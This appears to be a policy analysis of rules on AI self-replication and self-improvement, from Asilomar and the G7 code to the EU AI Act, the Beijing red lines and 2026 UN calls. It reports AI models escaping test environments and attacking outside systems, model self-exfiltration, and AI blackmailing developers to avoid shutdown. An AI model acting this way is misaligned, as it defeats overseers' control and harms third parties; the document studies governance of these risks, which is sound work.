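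The other precedent is closer in subject, though it concerned machines that did not exist. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1986 warning by the engineer K. Eric Drexler that tiny self-replicating machines might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler and eleven others worked on guidelines for developing such machines safely. A draft from June 2000 ruled out artificial replicators that could replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Unlike Principle 22, this rule restricted what a machine could do and where, regardless of the designer's intentions.

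The guidelines also recommended the broadcast architecture as a way to comply. In this design, the replicators don't carry complete instructions and depend on a central computer to send them each step. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* explains that the replicators stop copying themselves if someone unplugs the computer. Freitas and Merkle think this design virtually rules out replication outside a highly artificial setting.

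When an AI agent's weights stay on the developer's servers, any partial copies it makes have the same weakness, because they stop working when the developer cuts off access. Publishing the weights removes this protection. The comparison therefore supports rules on where weights may go, which Principle 22 does not mention.

It is weaker as evidence that developers would accept such a rule. Nobody in 1999 had a replicator to give up, and Jacobstein was still asking in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* whether the guidelines were justified in treating self-replicating assemblers as feasible even in theory. Freitas and Merkle also expected medical devices that could not replicate to be simpler, smaller and more efficient than ones that could, so a manufacturer would lose nothing by leaving the ability out. Developers of AI agents have the opposite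 incentive, because an agent that can set up any program on a rented server can probably set up a copy of itself too, and removing that skill would make it less useful for ordinary work.

### California's two resolutions

California's legislature twice considered endorsing the 23 principles and did so once. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced the first resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August and took effect as a chaptered resolution on 7 September, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The resolution supported the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, and required nothing of companies. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute called the vote historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

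A nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0 in August 2023. It did not advance past the Senate's judiciary committee, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, wrongly marks it as enacted on 30 November 2024, the day the two-year legislative session ended.

The unanimous votes are weak evidence of support for controls on self-improvement. *ACR 96* (2023), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests using the principles for policy on facial recognition, licence-plate readers and social media algorithms, but mentions self-improvement only where it reprints Principle 22. No organisation registered support or opposition, though AI companies would probably have taken more interest in a measure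 that imposed obligations on them.

### Who should write the rules

Blue and Hogan mainly object to the Asilomar model, in which invited experts meet, agree on principles and leave the public and regulators to react. They argue that it lets the people who profit from a technology decide which of its risks count. Several prominent critics of the AI industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended the 2017 conference nor signed the principles. Bill Hibbard, who had attended the institute's previous conference, similarly argues in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that without openness about AI systems, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably.

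The strongest evidence for this criticism comes from the biologists. Many organisers of the 1975 meeting attended a follow-up in 2000, where participants concluded that the original model no longer suited new technologies. One reason was that commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it "will simply be too late". Corporate scientists already dominated much of the leading AI research by 2017.

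Aguirre said in defence that the organisers wanted a diverse group but also wanted to rely on developers, who understand what the systems can do and where they may be going. This is a good reason to include developers, particularly for something as technical as Principle 22, but it doesn't show that they should decide how much risk everyone else must accept. The institute invited public discussion and California's elected legislators endorsed the principles, but only after the wording was final.

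Blue and Hogan also argue that speculation about future catastrophes distracts from the harms AI already does and the companies responsible. This criticism of Principle 22 is somewhat weaker now that AI companies measure how much of their own research AI carries out. The institute also has not used the principles to keep governments from intervening. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in", which would give the public a say it did not have at Asilomar.

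Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, defended norms that have no legal force. He told Gizmodo that the United States had never signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but kept to it anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. But that norm rested on a treaty that most countries had joined and that defined what a landmine was, and other governments could tell when someone had laid one. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that a company had broken Principle 22, because the company could dispute whether its system was "designed to" improve itself, whether the improvement was rapid, and whether its precautions were strict.

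## The G7 code of conduct and the European rules that share its wording

The Asilomar principles did not specify who had to carry them out, but six years later the G7 governments addressed their own text to the organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union began the Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code. According to the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, the code is now a major part of a wider policy framework, which also includes principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

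The G7's guiding principles and its code share eleven headings, which run from risk assessment to personal data. *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* gives only a short explanation under each heading and no list of risks, so it does not mention self-replication. The code does, in the explanatory text under the first heading, as part of the fourth of seven risks. A company that endorsed only the principles would have made no specific commitment about models that copy themselves.

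### What developers undertake to do

The first of the code's eleven actions is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. For a company about to release a new model, this means testing whether the model can copy itself or train other models. Both the company's staff and independent outsiders should run tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should work in secure environments, which matters more for this risk than for most because the model could escape during a test. They should test at several points in the model's life, above all before release. The company should take appropriate steps to reduce any problems they find and keep up-to-date documentation of its measures.

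Other actions add duties after the tests. The company should watch for incidents and new risks once the model is in use. With every significant release, it should publish a transparency report detailing its safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. It should also share information about dangerous capabilities, "intended or unintended", with other developers and, as appropriate, with public authorities. The same passage mentions "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The OECD, the international economic organisation on whose AI principles the code builds, uses "AI actors" to mean the people and organisations that build or operate AI, so the phrase covers a user who strips out a model's safeguards, not a model that evades them.

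All these duties depend on the company's own judgement. Developers commit to consider each risk on the list "as appropriate", and to act in proportion to the risk. The code sets no test result at which a developer must stop. Suppose one company's model completes a self-replication task in 5% of attempts and another's in 60%. Both companies could release their models after taking whatever precautions they thought suitable. The code's nearest thing to a standard is that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", a term it does not define.

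Under a less noticed duty in the code, developers should try to make the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system traceable. This adds little on self-replication, but it could be useful because it bears directly on models that train other models. A log of chip activity may not show whether a person or an agent decided to start a training run, but a record of the decision would. A company that kept such records could show which of its models had written training data for which others, and whether a person had approved each run. The code does not specify records this detailed, and few companies would volunteer them to the public.

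### Reporting to the OECD

In the code, the G7 governments promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations follow it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for this purpose. Organisations that choose to take part answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, including Fujitsu and NTT, pledged to complete the first round.

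The framework makes companies' practices easier to compare, but it is not well suited to tracking self-replication. Companies describe their general practices, whereas the ability to self-replicate changes from one model to the next, and the tests they describe may have been run on a model they have since replaced. The code calls for attention to each risk only as appropriate, so a company could describe its testing at length without mentioning self-replication. Companies also write their own answers, so readers learn what a company says it tests for, but not how good the tests are. The transparency reports that should accompany each significant release are a better source, because they should contain results for a particular model.

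### The sentence that resembles a ban

The code contains one general prohibition. Organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI systems in ways that weaken democracy, particularly harm people or communities, help terrorists, promote criminal misuse, or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 governments call such conduct "not acceptable", which is much stronger language than in the risk list.

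A model spreading beyond anyone's control would surely pose a substantial risk to safety and security. But the sentence restricts how systems are developed and deployed, not what they are able to do. A developer that discovered in a sealed laboratory that its model could self-replicate, and kept it there, would have done nothing unacceptable. Giving the model internet access, a means of payment and no supervision might well be unacceptable. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since the danger depends heavily on where the model runs and who can stop it. The weakness is that developers decide for themselves whether the risk is substantial, and one willing to release such a model would presumably decide that it was not.

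The risk list would also make no sense if the sentence banned the ability itself. A developer has to build a model before testing it for self-replication, so the governments must have expected that some models would turn out to have the ability.

The general prohibition works better against a criminal who tells an agent to spread, because it makes no exception for human approval. A ban on unapproved copying might miss this case. However, the two G7 documents differ by one word. Under the guiding principles, organisations should not deploy systems in a way that would "enable" criminal misuse, while under the code they should not "promote" it. A company that publishes the weights of a model able to copy itself arguably enables criminals without promoting what they do. The change may be a drafting accident, but it makes the code, the more detailed document, weaker on this point.

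### From the White House to the AI Act

The phrase about copying goes back to voluntary commitments by seven companies, which the US government announced on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to give "significant attention" in their red-teaming to five areas of risk, including the capacity of models to copy themselves. The list does not include models that train other models. The Biden administration also said in the document that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

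The G7 code followed three months later and reused some of the American sentences. In both texts, for example, the item on cyberattacks includes the same reminder that such abilities may be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The G7 governments added the words "or training other models" to the item on self-replication. They did not explain the addition in the code, but the reason may have been that a model that trains a slightly different successor has not copied itself, so testers who looked only for copies would miss it.

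Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, repeats the longer phrase. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the purpose of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties on their own. Recital 110 credits only "international approaches", but its source is fairly clearly the G7 code, because it also repeats the G7's unusual warning about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The recital's list begins with an item that the G7 list lacks, which covers misuse and unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

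| | White House commitments | G7 code | Recital 110 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | October 2023 | 2024 |
| Wording | The capacity of models to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Risks from models "making copies of themselves", "self-replicating" or "training other models" | The same as in the G7 code |
| What companies should do | Give the capacity significant attention in red-teaming | Consider the risk, as appropriate, in testing and mitigation | Nothing under the recital alone; it helps to interpret a binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
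| Which models | Major public releases more powerful than any model then available | The most advanced AI systems, at every stage of their life | General-purpose models that could pose systemic risks |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Explanatory text in a binding law |

The change from "capacity" to "risks" means a company has to examine more than whether a model can copy itself. A company that measured only capacity would treat two equally capable models alike, even if the developer of one had made it far more dangerous, such as by publishing its weights or giving it unrestricted internet access. The American red-teaming commitment also covers only public releases, so a company could use a model internally for months, including to build the next one, without having to test it for self-replication. The G7 governments closed this gap, at least on paper, by including every stage from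 design to use.

### Why "training other models" cannot be a prohibition as it stands

Listing "training other models" as a risk does little harm, because a company can review what its models are doing, decide that most of it is routine, and concentrate on the rest. A law that banned AI systems from training other models would make the routine cases offences.

A ban on models training other models would prohibit distillation and training on synthetic data, which are ordinary practice across the industry. A company that has a large model write practice questions for a smaller one that can run on a phone would be in breach. So would a hospital that has a model label old case notes to train a program that sorts new ones. The wording also sets no minimum size for the trained model. If a shop owner asks an AI agent to forecast next month's sales, and the agent fits a simple statistical formula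 to past figures, it has technically trained a model.

Exempting small models would not help much either, because developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also train on synthetic data. A ban without further qualification would therefore stop nearly all advanced AI development, even at companies whose staff approve every step. People who want that outcome would do better to propose it openly.

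The phrase leaves out who decides, which later drafters have added. Ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 wrote of replication without explicit human approval, and the EU's code of practice refers to "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The word "autonomously" excludes the phone model, the hospital and the shop, but it leaves the harder problem of how much a person must do for the training not to count as autonomous. For example, an engineer who approves a hundred runs a day without reading the proposals has approved them only in name. The EU code's glossary does not define the word, but this matters less than it would in a criminal statute, because the EU drafters use it to describe a risk that companies must assess.

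### How the EU turned the recital into duties

Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that could have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not specify how to assess the risks, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers dangerous capabilities.

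Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition lists self-replication and self-improvement as possible causes, along with deception, resistance to changes in goals and the autonomous creation of AI models.

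This is a better arrangement than the G7's. The G7 list treats copying itself as the risk, while the European chapter treats it as something that could cause people to lose control. A commercial service that starts extra instances to meet demand therefore needs no special exception, because the company can still shut them all down. The chapter also lists the abilities to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" among the sources of risk that companies should look at. It lists automating AI research separately, so a company can't ignore automated research just because people still supervise it.

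A signatory works through the risk in several steps:

1. It writes a safety framework in advance. This sets out risk tiers, the safeguards that each tier requires, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.
2. During development it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute.
3. Before it puts the model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable.
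4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It reports the process and the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keeps the main records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

Signatories also commit to decide whether to go ahead with a model based on this assessment. If a company concluded that its model might escape and copy itself, and could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it would have to hold the model back. That is the closest the chapter comes to a prohibition. But the company writes the acceptance criteria itself, much as it sets the capability thresholds in its own safety policy. It must justify the criteria to the AI Office and keep its framework at least up to the state of the art, which limits how far it can differ from other companies. The chapter sets no fixed point at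 which self-replication becomes unacceptable for every company.

The European security provisions go further than the G7 code in one respect, which is that they count AI models as possible insider threats. In most security rules, the term means dishonest employees. The provisions mention "model self-exfiltration", in which a model moves its own weights out of secure storage, so signatories need to consider this threat as well as theft.

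The drafters also invoke the precautionary principle, which Bartosch and colleagues criticized the Asilomar text for omitting. They use it more modestly than those critics wanted, without requiring anyone to agree in advance on what to forbid. Signatories accept that they should consider current trends in research and development when they identify risks, so a company could not dismiss self-replication merely because its present model fails tests of that ability.

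Signing the code is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that stay out or leave must still comply with the AI Act if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and they must demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

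### Enforcement in late 2026

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now request information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

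The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. By then AI agents from several companies had been involved in hacking incidents, and on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

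Two of the incidents may lead to the first formal investigations. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in October how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies. Stanciuc's account does not suggest that either company's models copied their weights to other computers, but autonomous self-replication would require, among other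 steps, breaking out of a test environment and into other people's machines.

The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. Stanciuc's article mentions one possible answer, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly. This argument seems stronger if a company was already selling the model, because the exemption would no longer apply.

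The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly, even though a model that attacks real companies is acting in the real world. A court may eventually have to decide whether the exemption applies.

The outcome matters more for self-replication than for most other risks. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a released model that gives dangerous advice, but if a model copies itself to unknown computers during a test, a recall order would not remove the copies. Rules that apply only once a model is on the market would take effect after the time when they would help most.

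The AI Office also has few people working on AI safety, about 40 of its 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

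### The dispute over voluntary codes

Few people have defended voluntary commitments as sufficient. The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time to pass, and that the commitments would meanwhile provide "some measure of accountability" and a framework for later government action.

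Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, was less satisfied with the same commitments. In comments that CNAS (2023) published, he said the administration had been active on AI risk, but mostly through "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks", and that going further would take action by Congress and international agreement "beyond just principles". His criticism applies equally to the G7 code. Endorsing the code does not oblige a government to pass a law, and a company that endorses it and then ignores it faces embarrassment at most.

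Later events in Europe partly support both sides. EU legislators put the G7 wording into a binding law within a year, and the European safety chapter cites the recital that contains it in selecting the risks that companies must assess. Without an agreed phrase to borrow, legislators might have left self-replication out, since it was a fairly obscure worry in 2023. This is roughly what Davis Wright Tremaine predicted for voluntary texts, although it happened in Brussels rather than Washington.

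However, the phrase had no legal consequences until legislators attached a duty, a regulator and a fine to it. It is also hard to tell whether the G7 code changed what any company did. In July 2023, three months before the code appeared, METR had described how self-replication might happen, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the White House that they would test for it. For companies like these, the code mainly restated an existing promise. It could have made more difference to developers that had promised nothing, but they also had the least reason to sign.

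A voluntary code can still be useful if there is a law behind it. A company that leaves the European code of practice remains subject to the AI Act and loses the benefit of having the Commission focus on its adherence to the code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* presents adherence as a simpler and more predictable way to comply. A company loses no comparable benefit by abandoning the G7 code.

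## International calls for a red line, from Beijing to the United Nations

The G7 governments treated self-replication as a risk for companies to look for and reduce. Less than five months later, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed forbidding both self-replication and recursive self-improvement without human approval and help. Campaigners, UN officials and heads of government have since taken up parts of the proposal, but later joint government statements stop well short of a ban.

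### The Beijing line

The Beijing meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. The statement IDAIS published afterwards contains five red lines. The first rules out any AI system that would "be able to" copy or improve itself unless people gave explicit "approval and assistance". The others concern power-seeking, cyberattacks, deception and help with weapons of mass destruction.

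The word "able" makes this a limit on what a system can do, so a model capable of copying itself unaided could cross the line even if it had never made a copy.

"Approval and assistance" sets two conditions. Approval must be explicit, which presumably excludes a general instruction to finish a job by any means. Assistance means that a person also contributes something the system can't do without, such as entering a key that releases the weights. If an engineer tells an agent to copy itself and the agent carries out every step, it has approval but no assistance, and it has shown that it can replicate without help. On a strict reading, the agent crosses the red line even though its owner wanted the copy.

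This strictness is useful because a ban that depends on consent might miss a criminal who orders an agent to spread. The Beijing line would apply earlier, since it forbids building an agent that can spread unaided. Requiring assistance also makes approval harder to fake. The scientists partly addressed fakery in their line on deception, under which no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross the other lines.

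The drawback of the Beijing line is its breadth, because an agent can use the ordinary skill of setting up programs on servers to copy itself. A developer with well-guarded weights could argue that its agent cannot copy itself, but the same agent would cross the line once the developer published the weights. "Improve itself" is broader still, since the scientists made no exception for small changes. An agent that rewrites its standing instructions after a failed task has made itself slightly better without anyone's help.

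They extended the line to the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, which covers a model that trains its own successor. Unlike the G7 phrase "or training other models", this wording does not cover a hospital's model that trains a small program to sort case notes, because the program is far weaker than the model that trained it.

"Similar" is hard to measure, though, since a new model may write better code than its maker but worse prose. If a regulator counted a new system as similar only when it got at least 90% of its maker's score on a set of tests, a model could build a version of itself that gets 85% and needs a quarter of the chips. The rule would not cover that version, which could spread more easily than an exact copy because it needs fewer chips. So although a weaker successor raises little concern about self-improvement, it may pose a greater risk of uncontrolled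 copying than a stronger one.

The scientists said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, for example through tests or mathematical proofs. They wanted governments to register the largest training runs, and they wanted access to world markets to depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard. They conceded that researchers still had to develop ways to make the lines testable.

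### Who signed in Beijing

The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement, about half of them Chinese. They include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, the governance scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Western signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who, like Yao, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also signed.

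The Chinese group included people who build AI commercially, such as Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The Western signatories came almost entirely from universities and non-profits, and none worked for a leading American AI company. The statement is therefore better evidence of agreement among scientists than of what the leading companies would accept.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doing so at a private meeting committed their government to very little. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and again presented its statement to Chinese officials.

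### What ministers accepted in Seoul

Ministers discussed the subject two months after the Beijing meeting, at an AI summit in Seoul. The European Union and 27 countries, including the United States, signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May 2024. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024).

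In the text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight. Their examples include "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", which uses METR's term from 2023.

The ministers asked for less human involvement than the scientists had. "Approval or permission" only requires a person to agree, so an agent that copies itself on an engineer's instruction would not be a concern. The ministers did not mention self-improvement by name, although "adaptation" may cover some of it. They usefully distinguished capability from propensity, either of which they thought could pose a severe risk.

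The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes an agreement by ministers to develop shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". The agreement did not forbid anything, and a company whose model passed a threshold could still release it after adding safeguards. The ministers also called for more data on the risks from highly capable agents. This was still risk management, but governments had now accepted that they should set the thresholds together instead of leaving each company to choose its own.

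### A deadline of the end of 2026

A campaign renewed the demand for a prohibition in September 2025 with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a letter released at the start of the UN General Assembly's session. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The letter urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational by then, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

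More than 300 people and 90 organisations now support the campaign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as a company, which no leading American developer has done.

The campaigners endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One of their examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They credit this example to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from the Beijing wording in two ways. It adds "significantly", which is an improvement because it exempts an agent that edits its own instructions. It also drops the requirement for human assistance, which is probably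 a mistake. A system that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without permission too, unless it needs something that a person controls.

The campaigners based their deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement to be in force partly on forecasts. They cite a 2024 safety evaluation by Google DeepMind in which experts thought AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025. The median forecast was 2027, just after the deadline.

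Even if every step of their own plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by the letter's deadline for working enforcement. They suggested that a group of willing countries raise the idea in the G7 and G20, that states endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July define them more clearly. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or ministers would issue a joint statement launching them.

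### Chinese government texts

Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing line, but the Chinese government has not adopted it as a prohibition. In September 2024, a national standards committee issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of risks, much like the one in the G7 code, includes self-replication as one way AI might escape human control in the future.

Some people close to the Chinese government have asked for red lines of a different kind. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan province, wanted the government to set limits because of threats to jobs and data security. One of the speakers was Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Global Call campaigners count Premier Li Qiang among the political leaders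 who have supported binding international guardrails on AI, but this general support doesn't show where China would put them.

### September 2026

By September 2026 AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". By his standard, the OpenAI models that had reached Hugging Face in July were already too powerful. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Türk called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines.

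A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a republished UN News report. He wanted the states that host leading AI companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do, and make companies examine their effects on human rights.

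Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit their use of self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. The source for this request is *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), a statement by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which supports such a limit. The UN News report omits the request, so it may have been a small part of the letter. Still, senior UN officials rarely single out self-improvement. The request is milder than the Beijing line, since "limit" allows some use to continue and the restriction would end once the safety research was complete.

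Heads of government were more cautious. On 21 September, as the General Assembly opened, Finland and Norway led a joint statement, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

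The leaders insist that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", a condition an escaped copy would not meet, but they do not mention copying or self-improvement or use the term "red line". They also leave the thresholds undefined, and the only response they propose when a model crosses one is a meeting of states. This vagueness probably helped attract signatories as different as Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

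The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Of the seven governments behind the G7 code, only Canada and Germany signed, along with the European Commission. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. The call remains open to leaders of other countries.

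On 24 September, civil-society organisations led by AI Safety Connect, which had also signed the Global Call, replied by asking for a verified threshold. In their text, the leaders had mentioned verification and thresholds as things a future institution might handle, whereas a verified threshold requires someone other than the developer to establish whether a model has reached it.

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, went further and called on every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also wanted licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, Brakel asked governments to invest in hardware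 that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Brakel spoke of limiting self-improvement until it is safe, while Aguirre wanted its development to stop, so a company that halved the share of research its agents do might meet Brakel's demand but not Aguirre's.

### Whether governments have met the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, governments have not reached the international agreement that the Global Call asked for, and they are almost certain to miss its end-2026 deadline. The statement of 21 September comes closest to the joint declaration in the campaigners' plan, but its signatories listed no prohibitions and launched no treaty negotiations. There has been diplomatic interest, including contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in six months, but it has not produced a rule backed by an enforcement body.

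### The case against red lines

One objection is that people agree on red lines only because they mean different things by them. Experts at one of the campaign's meetings named seven areas in which red lines might be needed, including loss of control. But in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), the organisers say that the specific lines and recommendations "do not represent full consensus among participants". It is much easier to agree that loss of control is unacceptable than to decide how much an agent may do before its overseers have lost control of it.

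Proposed red lines also differ in the kind of thing they restrict. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a consultation whose participants wanted to prohibit or suspend AI that is incompatible with human rights and dignity, a restriction on what people do with AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes unauthorised self-replication as a behaviour that AI systems must not engage in. The Beijing scientists would forbid the ability itself. A model that could copy itself but never had would therefore be legal under the Forum's approach and illegal under the scientists' approach.

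This is a good argument against making the existing texts law, but a weaker one against writing a better text. Türk's examples show that a line can be fairly concrete, since people can often establish whether a model left its test environment. But his test identifies a model as too powerful only after it has escaped. A line based on ability gives an earlier warning, though it is harder to agree on what counts as being able.

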